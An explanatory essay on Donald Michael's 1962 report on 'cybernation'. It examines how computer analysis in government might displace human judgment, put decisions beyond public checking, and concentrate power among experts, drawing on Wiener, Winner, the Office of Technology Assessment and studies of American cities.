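# Donald N. Michael on computers, human judgment and the concentration of decision-making power

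## Who was Donald Michael, and what did he mean by "cybernation"?

Donald N. Michael was an American social psychologist who studied how new technology changes society and government. In January 1962 the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research centre in Santa Barbara, California, published his report "Cybernation: The Silent Conquest". "Cybernation" was his own word for automation and computers taken together. Michael tried to look about twenty years ahead, and most of the report concerns jobs and leisure, with a shorter part on government. He expected officials to rely on computers for many of their largest decisions, and he doubted that the public, or most elected politicians, could follow the reasoning well enough to check it.

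### Michael's career

Michael studied war before he turned to cybernation. In the mid-1950s he worked for the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that assessed weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Selin and Collyns's bibliography of his writings lists a confidential 1954 paper on the psychological effects of atomic attack on ground troops. He spent much of the next few years on civil defence. He observed the federal control centres during Operation Alert, a national civil defence exercise, and gave Congress his views on how civilians would behave under atomic bombardment and on the psychology of shelter and evacuation. Later he studied how to manage large fallout shelters.

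From 1957 he also wrote about space flight, mostly about how it would affect public opinion and values and how social scientists might use it. In December 1961, a month before the report on cybernation, the Brookings Institution in Washington published his proposals for research on the social effects of peaceful space activities. By then he was director of planning and programs at the Peace Research Institute, also in Washington.

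His university career came later. *Technology and the Management of Change* (Michael, 1973) lists him as professor of planning and public policy, and of psychology, at the University of Michigan, and in it he names the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn as his mentor. He joined the Club of Rome, the international group behind *The Limits to Growth*, and died in November 2000. The journal *Futures* called him one of the intellectual fathers of futures studies when it introduced his last article there, *Some observations regarding a missing elephant* (2001).

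One early paper matters most here because it shows that Michael had first-hand experience of working with analysts. *Some Factors Tending to Limit the Utility of the Social Scientist* (Michael, 1957) is a revised version of a talk he had given the year before to a panel on military sociology. He was then at the National Science Foundation. He had "considerable hope" for what social scientists could contribute to military systems analysis, but he and other social scientists had run into difficulties that kept their value low. These arose most often when a study had to evaluate "behavioral or institutional stress", that is, how people and organisations hold up under pressure. He thought that analysts and social scientists who understood these difficulties could reduce them.

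Five years later he cited this paper in support of a harsher judgment. He wrote that many operations researchers and systems analysts had great trouble with the ambiguous and less "logical" sides of society, for reasons of personality as well as training. The 1957 talk was about limits on the usefulness of social scientists, while the 1962 sentence is about the temperament of the people they worked beside. The footnote shows that Michael had first-hand experience of these people, which gives his claim some support, but far less than a survey of analysts would.

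### Systems analysis

Systems analysis uses mathematical models, often run on computers, to compare policies or weapons by their estimated costs and results. It grew out of the operations research of the Second World War. A typical wartime question was which formation bombers should fly to reach targets deep in Germany. That problem had few variables, and the best formation was clearly the one with the fewest losses for a given amount of destruction. After the war, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, took on much bigger choices, such as which weapons to develop for a conflict many years away.

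Suppose an air force has a fixed sum to spend and must choose between buying more bombers and building shelters for the ones it has. An analyst first picks a measure of success, say the number of bombers that would survive a surprise attack, and then uses a model to estimate that number under each plan. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the enemy's missiles, which nobody knows, so the analyst has to assume a figure. Shelters may be much the better choice if the missiles are inaccurate but useless if they are accurate, so a careful analyst runs the model again with other figures to see whether the ranking changes.

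The better practitioners were modest about this. Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, wrote in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955) that the analyst might have to settle for a better solution instead of the best one, or merely find out which assumptions most affected the answer. He also made the larger claim that the method could combine the knowledge of many experts into solutions beyond any individual expert's judgment. If he was right, a result that no single expert could have reached would also be hard for any single expert to check.

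A decade after his report, Michael thought the prestige of defence work had helped these techniques to spread, because people reasoned that methods that were good for weapons must be good for other parts of society too.

### What the word covers

Michael explained in a footnote that he had invented "cybernation" to avoid repeating "automation and computers" on every page. He took it from "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines. Wiener had taken his word from the Greek for "steersman". Michael already knew the field, having contributed a paper on cybernetics and human behaviour to an Army medical course in 1954.

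The definition covers two classes of machine. The first class automatically performs sensing and physical tasks, such as rolling steel, mining coal, weaving cloth or sorting oranges. Most people meant these machines when they spoke of automation. The second class consists of computers, which carry out "routine or complex logical and decision-making tasks" at great speed. Michael saw the two classes as ends of a single range, with mixed systems in between. In an oil refinery, for example, a computer interprets readings from the plant and adjusts the process. He also placed routine data processing, such as the handling of social security records and simple census tables, in the middle of the range because it gives people the basis for controlling, or at least understanding, what is going on.

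By 1961, the most advanced uses of computers included analysing share portfolios, working out the best mix of crops and livestock for a farm, and simulating the flight of rockets that nobody had yet built. Planners also used computers to run war games with very many variables.

Michael applied the word "cybernation" to both a mechanical orange sorter and a war game because he saw both as products of the same way of thinking. He borrowed the point from John Diebold, a writer on automation, who held that the new machines let people look at a whole process as one system instead of a string of separate steps. Michael suggested that, to automate building, designers would change the house until it needed no bricklaying, rather than invent a mechanical bricklayer. The electronics industry had already done something similar with printed circuits, which largely did away with wiring. He would later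 apply the same idea, that people redesign a task to suit the machine, to governing.

### Computers in government around 1961

By Michael's count, the federal government was already using 524 computers and was the main customer for more. He reported that fifty statisticians at the Census Bureau did tabulations in 1960 that had required 4,100 in 1950.

He gave no source for either figure, and neither is much evidence about decisions. The 524 is a count of machines and doesn't show what they did. The census comparison covers only tabulation and counts only statisticians, so it leaves out the people who programmed the machines and fed them data. Still, it shows why an agency with a great many forms would want a computer.

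Michael also described uses closer to policy. He wrote that military planners relied heavily on computer analyses and computer-based games to set military posture, and that civil defence planners were concentrating on the parts of survival after a nuclear attack that a computer could handle. He also cited a newspaper story from July 1961 about a machine that would help the CIA find one page among millions in a few seconds. He expected the same methods to spread to health, education, welfare, transport, urban development and foreign aid.

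### Why governments and firms would adopt them

Michael expected government and business to adopt these machines without being forced to, mainly because of competition. A firm that automated successfully could often undercut one that still relied on people. He quoted an official of an electrical company as saying that the only questions left were how far to go and how fast. He thought competition probably had the same effect between nations. Western Europe was well under way with automation, and the Soviet Union was making an all-out effort to bring computers into its economic planning.

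Michael also gave more mundane reasons for cybernation. With fewer employees, managers would have fewer union negotiations, mistakes and over-long coffee breaks to worry about. Computers also let an organisation put its plants and offices wherever land, labour or markets suited it and control them from elsewhere. And he expected the US population to grow by about 80 million within twenty years but the labour force by only 20 per cent, so machines would have to supply whatever output the extra workers could not.

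The reason most relevant to the argument about decisions is what he called the "rationalization" of management. A computer could show managers what was happening now and estimate the probable consequences of a particular decision. His example was a chain of clothing shops that sent punched sales tags to a computer centre every day. By each Wednesday afternoon, the centre had finished reports on what was selling and what wasn't. Michael saw no difference in principle between using computers this way and using them for economic policy or military strategy. In each case, the machine would free the people in charge from petty distractions and let them make more precise and better supported decisions. They would control current operations more closely and could plan changes using a computer's analysis of the future.

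Michael thought government had a further reason to use computers, because its data were so massive, and its problems had so many interacting parts, that only machines could work through the material in time for officials to act on it. So he described the choice as close to forced: if the criteria were "control, understanding, and profits", government and business would want to expand cybernation and "indeed would have to". The report needs to make this strong case for computers because the dangers it goes on to describe come from organisations that adopt them for good reasons and find that they work.

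He set out five assumptions about the next twenty years or so:

- International relations would keep the same general conditions.
- The weapons industries would go on supporting a major share of the economy.
- Other fields, including psychology and medicine, would make major discoveries and apply them.
- Population and the great urban regions would keep growing.
- Underlying social attitudes, and public and private goals, would not shift much.

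The first two amount to a continued Cold War and steady demand for secret military analysis. The last one makes the report a projection of where the country was heading if nobody changed course, since Michael concluded that people would need beliefs and goals far different from those they held. He also forecast, more boldly, that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as that of most middle-level staff. His argument about decisions does not depend on that forecast, because the military models he had in mind already existed.

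### Publication and first readers

The Center belonged to the Fund for the Republic, a foundation whose president was the educator Robert M. Hutchins. The Center's consultants included the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the physicist Isidor Rabi and the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas. It offered free sample copies of the report and placed no restrictions on the use of the text, which must have helped the report reach more readers. The *New York Times* ran an editorial on the report on 30 January under the headline "Is Man Obsolete?", and the Center reprinted the report in March.

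That same month the American trade magazine *Computers and Automation* (1962) reprinted the whole report, misspelling the author's name as "Michaels". Its editors remarked on how quickly the newspapers had taken up the report. They wrote that they were far from agreeing with all of it, but wanted people in the field to consider its ideas and argue about them.

Selin and Collyns trace the later reprints in a paperback anthology on automation the same year, a collection on the power of corporations in 1964, and a volume of readings for a Senate subcommittee on employment, followed by French and Italian translations. The anthology *The Compleat Computer* reprinted only the section on decisions.

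Early readers on the left took Michael's report to be about jobs. *Cybernation: The Trauma that Awaits Us*, published in the American socialist magazine *Dissent*, began by asking how many millions of workers automation would put out of work. Its opening paragraphs mention decisions only when quoting Michael's definition of a computer. This emphasis partly reflects Michael's own, since he spent about fifteen pages on employment and fewer than seven on decisions.

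The Marxist writer Paul Mattick answered at greater length in *The Economics of Cybernation* (Mattick, 1962), published in the journal *New Politics*. He said he would deal only with the economic side, and mainly objected that Michael had confused what engineers can build with what a capitalist economy can pay for. He argued that automation would come piecemeal, because new machinery needs capital, firms install it only where it protects their profits, and replacing a country's whole stock of equipment takes generations. He also accused Michael of a "fetishism of technology", of treating machines as the deciding force in society when social relations are. This criticism has some merit, although Michael had said cybernation was necessary for as long as the country chose to compete with others and to live by science.

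Mattick said almost nothing about decision-making. He quoted Michael's remark that centralised authority seemed to imply "a governing elite" which the public would accept, then went back to wages and investment. He could pass over the matter because he treated every advantage on Michael's list as a way of making production cheaper. But a general or a cabinet secretary may want a forecast of what a policy will do even if the forecast saves no money. Mattick's own economics allows for this, since he observed that government undertakings do not have to make a profit and expected cybernation to go furthest in armaments. The limits he found in private industry would therefore hardly have slowed the spread of computers in the Pentagon.

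## How would computers displace human judgment and put decisions beyond public checking?

Michael expected computers to take over some of the judgments that people used to make in the organisations that adopted them, and to change what planners there paid attention to. He also expected voters and most politicians to lose the ability to check the results.

### Planning moves up the organisation

To describe the effect on managers, Michael relied on "Management in the 1980's", a forecast by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. Industrial engineers had already taken over the planning of factory work from hourly workers. Leavitt and Whisler expected new specialists, such as operations researchers, to do the same to middle managers, whose day-to-day decisions would increasingly follow written operating rules. Top managers would do more of the innovating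 and planning, and large firms would become more centralised. Moving from middle to top management would become as hard as moving from hourly work to supervision.

If an analyst at head office writes a rule that calculates each shop's stock order from recent sales, the regional manager who used to decide the orders now only carries them out. The manager may know that a local factory is about to close, but the rule doesn't account for this. The orders still depend on human judgment, but the analyst exercised it only once, when writing the rule, far from the shops.

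Michael thought computers might absorb much of middle management's work in government too. He quoted the forecast mainly to ask where the displaced managers would find jobs, and later research has also mostly focused on the number of managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites an estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle-management jobs, about two million. But a later article, *Middle Management Downsizing*, reports that earlier research had found that the technology increased middle management, and that thirty years of study had produced inconsistent results. Counting managers doesn't test the part of the forecast that matters for decisions, because a firm can keep all its middle managers and still take away their discretion.

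### Machines that learn

Michael drew a different worry from Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that plays checkers. A simple version scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the pieces gained and their freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning version periodically stops to review past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those.

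Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had written the learning procedure but had not chosen the final weights, so might not be able to explain why the machine made a particular move. Wiener concluded that designers and operators lose "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which such a machine reaches its conclusions.

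He thought people might work out what these machines were doing only after they had done it, even though the machines were understandable in principle. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. War was a worse case. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the expense of national survival.

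Michael quoted two passages from this article, and in one he replaced Wiener's word "automatization" with "cybernation" in brackets. The change stretches Wiener's claim, because Wiener was discussing machines that learn, while Michael's word also covers machines that don't, such as orange sorters. Wiener thought that any automatic systems already in use for push-button war probably did not learn. When a model doesn't learn, the analysts who chose its assumptions can usually find out why it gave its answer, even if outsiders can't. Michael's argument about public checking requires only that outsiders can't find out, and he made it without mentioning Wiener.

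### The pull of the measurable

Michael thought computers would change what people noticed, even where people still made the decision. Planners would find security in well-drawn curves and elaborate displays, and attend mainly to the parts of a problem that a computer could process. In time, the values that suited this kind of analysis would seem the important ones.

Michael applied to government his earlier point about automated building, where designers change the house to suit the machine. Computers were especially useful for dealing with people in the mass, as in traffic control or the allocation of resources, so he feared that planners would choose goals for society that they could state in terms of the mass. They might come to treat an individual's complaint as too small to be worth the trouble, as the managers of large self-service stores did.

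His main example was civil defence, which he knew from his own work. He wrote that planners had concentrated on what a computer could handle and pushed psychological and social breakdown into the background, because they couldn't conveniently treat it statistically. This omission could be serious, because a model may estimate how many people survive the blast and fallout, but what happens to them next depends partly on whether they share food, go back to work and follow instructions. However, Michael cited no particular plan, and he was a social psychologist criticising planners for neglecting social psychology, so the example needs other evidence to support it.

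*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, offers some support. It describes deaths as the most important component of the damage "and the most calculable". The agency also warned that nobody could assess how quickly survivors would adapt to a radically unfamiliar environment and social structure, and that this limited the value of its estimates. The gap Michael had complained about was still there seventeen years later, but the agency's analysts had noticed it and told their readers, so analysts can resist the tendency to focus on what is measurable.

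A better example comes from the Vietnam War. In *Autonomous Technology*, a work of political theory, Winner (1977) described a 1966 evaluation of the American bombing of North Vietnam by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Pentagon. Military planners had assumed that the bombing would cut the North's supplies and break its will to fight. Intelligence staff carefully counted the physical damage, such as destroyed bridges and railway tracks, but did not systematically ask how it affected the enemy's ability or will to continue. The evaluators found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South at its current level, and had strengthened popular support for the North's government. The staff had plainly attended to what they could count, but Winner does not blame a computer for this, so the habit does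 not depend on one.

### Why outsiders could not check the result

Michael's argument about checking concerns privileged information, meaning data or analysis that only insiders can see when a decision is made, and what would happen if outsiders could see it too. It runs as follows:

1. The government has to use computers for many of its major problems, because people alone are too slow.
2. The inputs are confidential and costly. Only the government can carry out surveys on the necessary scale, and only an organisation with a government's decisions to make would find such a large computer system worth buying.
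3. The results make full sense only to people who know the programmed assumptions, which are the premises about the world that somebody has built into the program.
4. Suppose that new rules gave opposing parties and private organisations the raw data, the programs and computer systems of their own. Most people would still be unable to judge which of two programs was sounder, or whether the policies based on them were appropriate.
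5. The public opinion that counts would therefore come from a small part of the public, and that part would be divided. Some of its members could "follow the battles of the computers", while others would care about policy but know little of the computer world.

The point about cost is dated because computers are now much cheaper, but governments still hold data that nobody else can collect or see. Michael also overstated how much power access to such data gives. He called privileged access to information, when it is needed, "a sufficient if not always necessary condition" for gaining and keeping power. But a junior analyst may see a secret forecast and have no say in what happens next.

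Disclosure could in principle end the secrecy, so Michael's argument depends most on his claim that people would not understand what they were shown. His main evidence was military planning, where secrecy kept laymen from learning things they probably couldn't have understood anyway. He admitted that this might sound condescending, and added that some military people did not fully grasp how their own programs related to the real world.

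Michael also observed that an intelligent person had little basis for judging between economists who disagreed about the economy, or scientists who disagreed about the costs and results of sending people into space. Computers played a part in both disputes. But laypeople couldn't judge between economists before computers existed either, so these examples mostly show that expert arguments are hard to follow.

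Computers may still make things worse. Winner distinguished the visible complexity of a society with many specialists from the complexity that electronics conceals. Somebody had to attend to every step when people handled business face to face or on paper, but a computer hides those steps. An assumption that a planner would once have had to defend in a memorandum can go unnoticed inside a program.

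Michael thought the division among informed people was already visible in the debate over weapons and disarmament. One side accused its opponents of not knowing the computer-based "facts", and the opponents replied that people who relied on those facts were immoral or politically insensitive. Both sides simplified their case for Congress and the wider public, which caused confusion. The first side then produced even more impressive computer analyses, and the second tried to show that they were irrelevant.

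### An invented example

In an invented example, two government offices have each written a program to estimate how many people would die in a nuclear attack. Both offices assume that 100 million people are at risk, and that 60% of those without shelter and 20% of those who reach shelter will die. They disagree only about how many people will reach shelter in time.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
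| Share who reach shelter | 80% | 40% |
| Deaths among people in shelters | 16 million | 8 million |
| Deaths among people outside | 12 million | 36 million |
| Total deaths | 28 million | 44 million |

Both programs calculate deaths in millions as 100 × (0.2*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)), or 60 − 40*s*, where *s* is the share of people who reach shelter. Deaths rise by 4 million for every ten percentage points that share falls. Both programs use the same assumptions about what the bombs do, so the whole difference of 16 million comes from a guess about people's behaviour.

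Someone who sees only the two totals has no way to choose between them. Once the offices disclose their assumptions, that person can ask whether parents would first fetch their children from school, or how many people would hear a warning at three in the morning. These questions require no knowledge of programming, and a teacher or a bus driver may have a better idea of the answers than the analyst who typed in 80%.

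This weakens Michael's claim about open programs, because he treated checking a program and judging its assumptions as the same skill. Checking a program takes training, but people without that training can often judge an assumption about how people behave, as long as somebody has disclosed it and shown how much the answer depends on it. Michael wrote that the military models rested partly on assumptions of this kind, about the behaviour of both sides.

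The example is much simpler than a real model, which may contain dozens of assumptions that affect one another. It takes an expert to find the few that determine the answer. Most laypeople also couldn't judge the 60% and 20% figures, which depend on blast and radiation. So it is still true, as a weaker version of Michael's claim, that most people can't judge between programs unless someone who understands them is willing to explain where they differ.

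### Could rival experts do the checking?

The best reply to Michael is that citizens don't need to judge the programs themselves. People rely on doctors and engineers without checking their calculations, and a democracy could do the same with its experts if those with opposing interests checked one another. Winner discussed a version of this reply by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that nobody has to understand the whole of society to govern it well. Lindblom thought officials should make changes in small steps, and each important interest should have a "watchdog" somewhere in the government to object if a decision harms that interest.

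Congress tried to give itself such a watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces the idea to complaints in 1963, the year after Michael's report. Representative George Miller said of decisions from the executive branch, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money on it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Twelve lawmakers from both parties governed it, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science and Technology*.

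The Office was soon working on a problem much like the invented one. In September 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, presented computer calculations of what would happen if the Soviet Union aimed a one-megaton warhead at each of America's 1,054 long-range missile silos. According to *Limited Nuclear War*, an article by Drell and a colleague, the calculations gave about 800,000 civilian deaths if extensive civil defence protection was available and used. Schlesinger concluded that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks as unlikely by assuming they would kill huge numbers of civilians. Some senators were still sceptical, and the Office reviewed the figures for them. Its expert panel, which included Drell, reported in February 1975. The senators couldn't have checked the calculations themselves, but they could doubt the result and find people qualified to examine it.

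The 1979 report, which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote at the request of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, went further. For an attack with several thousand warheads, many of them on or near cities, it compared estimates from three parts of the executive branch:

- The Defense Department expected 155 to 165 million deaths if there was no civil defence and every weapon exploded at ground level.
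- The civil defence agency assumed that only half the weapons exploded at ground level, and expected 122 million.
- The arms control agency expected 105 to 131 million in a similar case.

The Office of Technology Assessment explained that the estimates rested on different assumptions about the size of the attack, the protection of the population and the mix of air and ground explosions, so an ordinary reader could see why official figures differed by as much as 60 million lives. This is strong evidence against the idea that open analysis would be useless to most people, but weaker evidence against Michael's worry about privileged information, because some of the material also had a classified version that only "qualified requesters" could get.

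Two criticisms of the Office also support Michael's argument. Critics complained that it took too long to define a study, gather opinions and write a report, so its work did not fit the pace of legislation. Michael had said that information gives power when people have it at the time they need it, and even a good analysis can't affect a vote if it arrives afterwards. Critics also said that the Office had too few ways for the public to contribute. It gave legislators their own experts, but citizens still had to trust both the legislators and the experts.

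The Office also depended for its funding on the politicians it advised. Congress stopped that funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government, after the Office had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Opponents argued that it duplicated the work of other bodies. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, its neutrality made it harder to defend, because it looked like one more source of information. Congress never repealed the law that set it up, and later turned to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The two totals count slightly different things, but the Congressional Research Service figures suggest a much smaller effort. So rival experts can do much of the checking if they have access to the data, enough time, and funding that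 survives a change of majority.

Winner doubted that even this would be enough. Michael expected a small group to understand the computers, while Winner thought that nobody, not even experts, could still understand how all the parts of a technological society fitted together. He thought each watchdog saw only its own area and might miss harm that came from several areas at once. He also doubted that technology assessment would change much, because assessors usually predict side effects and compare costs without questioning the system that produces them. He thought people tended to lose the power to direct large systems, even when they were formally in charge.

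One of Winner's cases predates computers. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the German advance in the west. Moltke answered that the deployment had taken a year to plan and that nobody could alter it. Winner acknowledged evidence that the army could have stopped. Like the layman Michael described, the Kaiser had to accept an expert's word about a system he didn't understand. A second expert with access to the railway timetables might have told him that Moltke was wrong. The case therefore supports consulting rival experts, as long as they are present when the decision is made.

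Rival experts help less when nobody can tell who made a decision. Winner cited a presidential panel that studied the Department of Defense in the late 1960s and often could not find where officials had made important decisions, or who deserved praise or blame for them. He tentatively suggested that engineers should build systems whose scale and structure non-experts could understand at once. A large military model could hardly meet that standard, but its owners could publish the few assumptions that determine its results, with the name of the official who approved them.

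## Who would gain power, and could they be held to account?

If outsiders can't check a decision, the insiders who understand it gain power. Michael expected these insiders to be scientists, engineers and analysts, and he described how they might move from advising officials to making policy themselves. Researchers who later studied computers in American local government found that the people already in charge usually gained the most.

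### From adviser to policy-maker

Michael thought a government that relied on computers would need executives with different training. Business had already started to choose top managers from people who had run engineering departments and laboratories, because they understood computer-based thinking and sympathised with it. The trend in government was less clear. Scientists had only recently become high-level advisers, but Michael was sure they would stay. The scientists acknowledged that people often confused the roles of adviser and policy-maker.

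Suppose a cabinet secretary has to choose between two missile projects, and the only person in the room who understands how they compare is an adviser, who recommends one. The adviser has in effect made the decision, even though the secretary signs the order and is the one the Senate confirmed.

Michael also speculated that analysts might have little patience with the "slow, ponderous, illogical, and emotional tendencies" of democracy, and that the emphasis on logic might encourage governments to recruit "authoritarian personalities". His only support for the second idea was that people who want to apply scientific logic to problems do not necessarily want to apply democratic principles in daily life. That is probably true, but it is just as true of lawyers and generals, and it gives no reason to think that analysts are more authoritarian than anyone else.

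Michael was bolder about life twenty years ahead. He pictured a small, "almost separate" society of computer experts, trained from childhood as intensively as ballerinas, whose understanding even many scholars would be unable to share. Most other people would work short hours. He suggested that a life built around private recreation might make them indifferent to public responsibility, and that this indifference, together with centralised authority, "would seem to imply" a governing elite that the public accepted.

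Michael worded this tentatively. His claim that the public would accept it depends on his forecast of mass leisure, though the rest of his argument about decisions does not. He also never said that the computer experts and the governing elite would be the same people. An expert can understand a machine and still take orders from someone who doesn't, so Michael needed a further reason to think that understanding the machines would lead to control of the government.

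A year before the report, in his farewell address of 17 January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower had warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Michael did not mention the speech. Eisenhower was partly concerned that federal contracts might come to dominate the country's scholars because research had become so expensive. Michael was more concerned that officials would depend on analysis they could not judge. Eisenhower looked to "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to keep the military and the arms industry in check, while Michael doubted that most citizens could become knowledgeable enough.

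### Congress and the long-range plan

Michael was more specific about how Congress might lose power. Computer models of public policy often have to cover long periods, because the effects of a change take time to average out. He hoped this would encourage officials to plan further ahead than the next budget. But members of Congress controlled policy largely by voting money for fairly short periods. If they had to approve plans that ran far beyond their time in office, some of their responsibility would "no doubt be transferred to the machines that invented the plans". He thought this might extend an existing trend of the government handing policy planning, and in effect policy-making, to private organisations such as RAND.

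A House member serves for two years, so a fifteen-year project would run through at least seven elections before anyone knew how it had turned out. Many of the members who approved it would have left by then, and the rest could say they had followed the analysis. Voters can't remove a computer or a RAND analyst, so nobody would be left to answer for the decision.

Michael's "no doubt" is too strong. Congress can approve a fifteen-year plan, still vote the money one year at a time, and cancel the project halfway through. Members would lose control only if they stopped examining each year's request closely, perhaps because the plan seemed too elaborate to interrupt. Michael wrote that long-range planning would require vast changes in the devices Congress used for control, and the Office of Technology Assessment later gave Congress one such device.

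He found the effect on business less clear. Large firms could afford better computers and pay more for people to do the thinking that machines could not. But small firms could buy computing from service companies and change direction more easily, and some of the best minds might find them more exciting. He was sure only that some firms would make disastrous mistakes through bad programming or by misreading the results, especially in the early years when planning by machine was fashionable. Unlike a firm, a defence department has no domestic competitors to punish it for such mistakes.

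### The remedies Michael considered

Michael considered several ways to control cybernation and found serious problems with all of them. A moratorium would stop almost all new technology and much of science, since research in many fields depended on computers. He thought this was out of the question as long as the country chose to compete with others.

He had little confidence in a new federal agency, because the existing regulators had never been known for using their powers vigorously. He also saw no reason to think Congress would approve an agency with wide enough powers before a crisis. The government would find it hard to make a case against a particular firm, because nobody could tell until well afterwards whether its machines had destroyed more work than they created. Competing firms were unlikely to see their common interest in restraint, and any agreement between them to regulate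 themselves would conflict with the antitrust laws.

Most of this discussion concerns jobs. A rule about which factories may automate would not help a voter check a military model. Michael also recognised that any public or private body strong enough to control cybernation would have to do far more national planning than Americans were used to. It would presumably need its own computers and analysts, so this remedy could enlarge the group whose power worried him.

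The remaining option was education, but schools would have to work out what people needed to know five, ten or twenty years ahead, and find teachers who could teach it. Michael wrote that there was only "the hope that most people can be educated for significant participation", with no evidence that anyone could do it. He expected schools to turn out more well-educated people, who might know some calculus and nuclear physics, but he thought even college graduates would be unable to follow the problems of government.

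### Did he change his mind about access?

Michael returned to the subject in *The Unprepared Society* (1968), a book about long-range planning. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that such planning was possible and necessary but might well be bad and even dangerous, because people who expected a lot from it were assuming good will and wisdom among leaders and citizens. He pointed to the vested interests of technocrats and warned that dissent would be impossible without access to data, programs and computer facilities.

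In 1962 he had imagined outsiders getting these same three things and concluded that most people would still be unable to judge between rival programs. The two positions are compatible, since people may need access to dissent even if it doesn't make most of them competent judges. But he now treated access as a condition for effective opposition, whereas in 1962 it had been a thought experiment. This fits the case for letting rival experts do the checking.

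Reviewers were less convinced by his hopes for education. Kirkus Reviews called his recommendations "sound but utopian". RAND, which Michael had used as his example of private policy-making, issued a more specific criticism in Dror's (1969) *Review of The Unprepared Society*. Dror disputed that anyone could teach social values, that such values would prepare future policy-makers for their decisions, and that people educated this way would reach leading positions. The last objection is particularly awkward for Michael because he had predicted that government would increasingly favour people with technical training and sympathies. If he was right, government might pass over the people he hoped to educate.

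Selin and Collyns list "Democratic Participation and Technological Planning" as a shortened version of an essay that Michael published in the journal *Daedalus* in autumn 1968. It therefore dates from the same year as the book and can't show that his views had changed by the time Westin (1971) placed it first in a group of chapters on databanks in *Information Technology in a Democracy*.

Michael's next relevant work came out of a dispute at his own university. *Who Decides Who Decides?* (Michael, 1977) considers who should decide whether a university may carry out recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genetic material from different organisms. The problem was similar to the one raised by computers, because few people understood the work and many might bear the risk. Since nobody could predict how far the new organisms would spread, Michael thought the whole world and future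 generations had a claim to take part in the decision. No institution could arrange that, so he settled for having the nation decide.

Michael cautiously favoured involving citizens, but warned that if universities gave up their exclusive right to decide, the damage to scientific inquiry might be as catastrophic as the accidents people feared. If citizens did join the deciding body, he wanted those who disagreed with the majority to have special resources to develop and publicise their case. He pointed out that the available facts reflected the choices of the people who had collected and paid for them. This further limits what access can achieve, because an organisation can open all its files and still have no data on the question its critics want answered.

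Michael came to treat access as necessary, and later added that dissenters needed a place in the decision and the means to argue their case. He did not reverse his 1962 view or claim that these measures would be enough. In 1977 he still thought it would take "time and much experience" to find out what worked.

### Who gained in American cities

By the mid-1970s, enough local governments had computers for researchers to study who had benefited. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, tested five rival hypotheses in 42 US cities with more than 50,000 people. All the cities used computers, but they differed in how advanced and how organised their systems were. In 1976 the researchers gave officials questionnaires and wrote case histories. They then judged whether computing had increased, decreased or not affected the influence of each kind of official.

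The technocratic hypothesis is closest to Michael's argument. It predicted that power would go to a new kind of urban planner, trained in statistics, modelling and simulation.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | What Kraemer and Dutton found |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Planners with computer skills | Gained influence in about 27% of cities |
| Bureaucratic | Top managers | Gained in about 27% |
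| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| Pluralist | All of these groups | Several groups gained, but one group's gain did not generally go with another's |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already had control | Best fit with the results |

Computing had affected the influence of at least one kind of official in about 80% of the cities. The shifts were usually small, and no single group gained influence in most of the cities. The share of cities where the technocrats, the planners, gained is a little uncertain, because Kraemer and Dutton gave it as about 27% in their results and about a third in their discussion.

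Computing tended to shift influence towards the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, and towards the manager in cities where the council employed a professional manager. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, the planners and departments gained influence at the top manager's expense. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing mostly reinforced existing power.

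Councils are legally supposed to supervise city managers, but councils lost influence four times as often as they gained it. The people who actually ran the city gained influence, which probably made them harder for elected representatives to control in some places.

An earlier survey suggests how managers did it. *Technology and Urban Management* (Dutton and Kraemer 1977) reports on questionnaires sent in spring 1975 to the 403 US cities with at least 50,000 people and the 310 counties with at least 100,000. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties responded. About 43% of chief executives said they received computer-generated reports from departments often or very often, and 56% said their staff used computer-generated information that often in preparing reports. Dutton and Kraemer used these answers to measure how far computing served top managers. Local legislators received computer-generated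 information considerably less often.

Executives who scored higher on this measure were more likely to think that computers had improved their information for decisions and increased superiors' control over subordinates. This held after Dutton and Kraemer controlled for each executive's attitude to computing. They inferred that top managers had gained power over lower-level managers, staff, citizens who used public services, and lay officials such as council members. This evidence is indirect, because the executives reported their own impressions and the survey did not measure what anyone else had lost. The 1979 ratings, which showed gains for managers in only about a quarter of cities, are a better guide to how common such shifts were.

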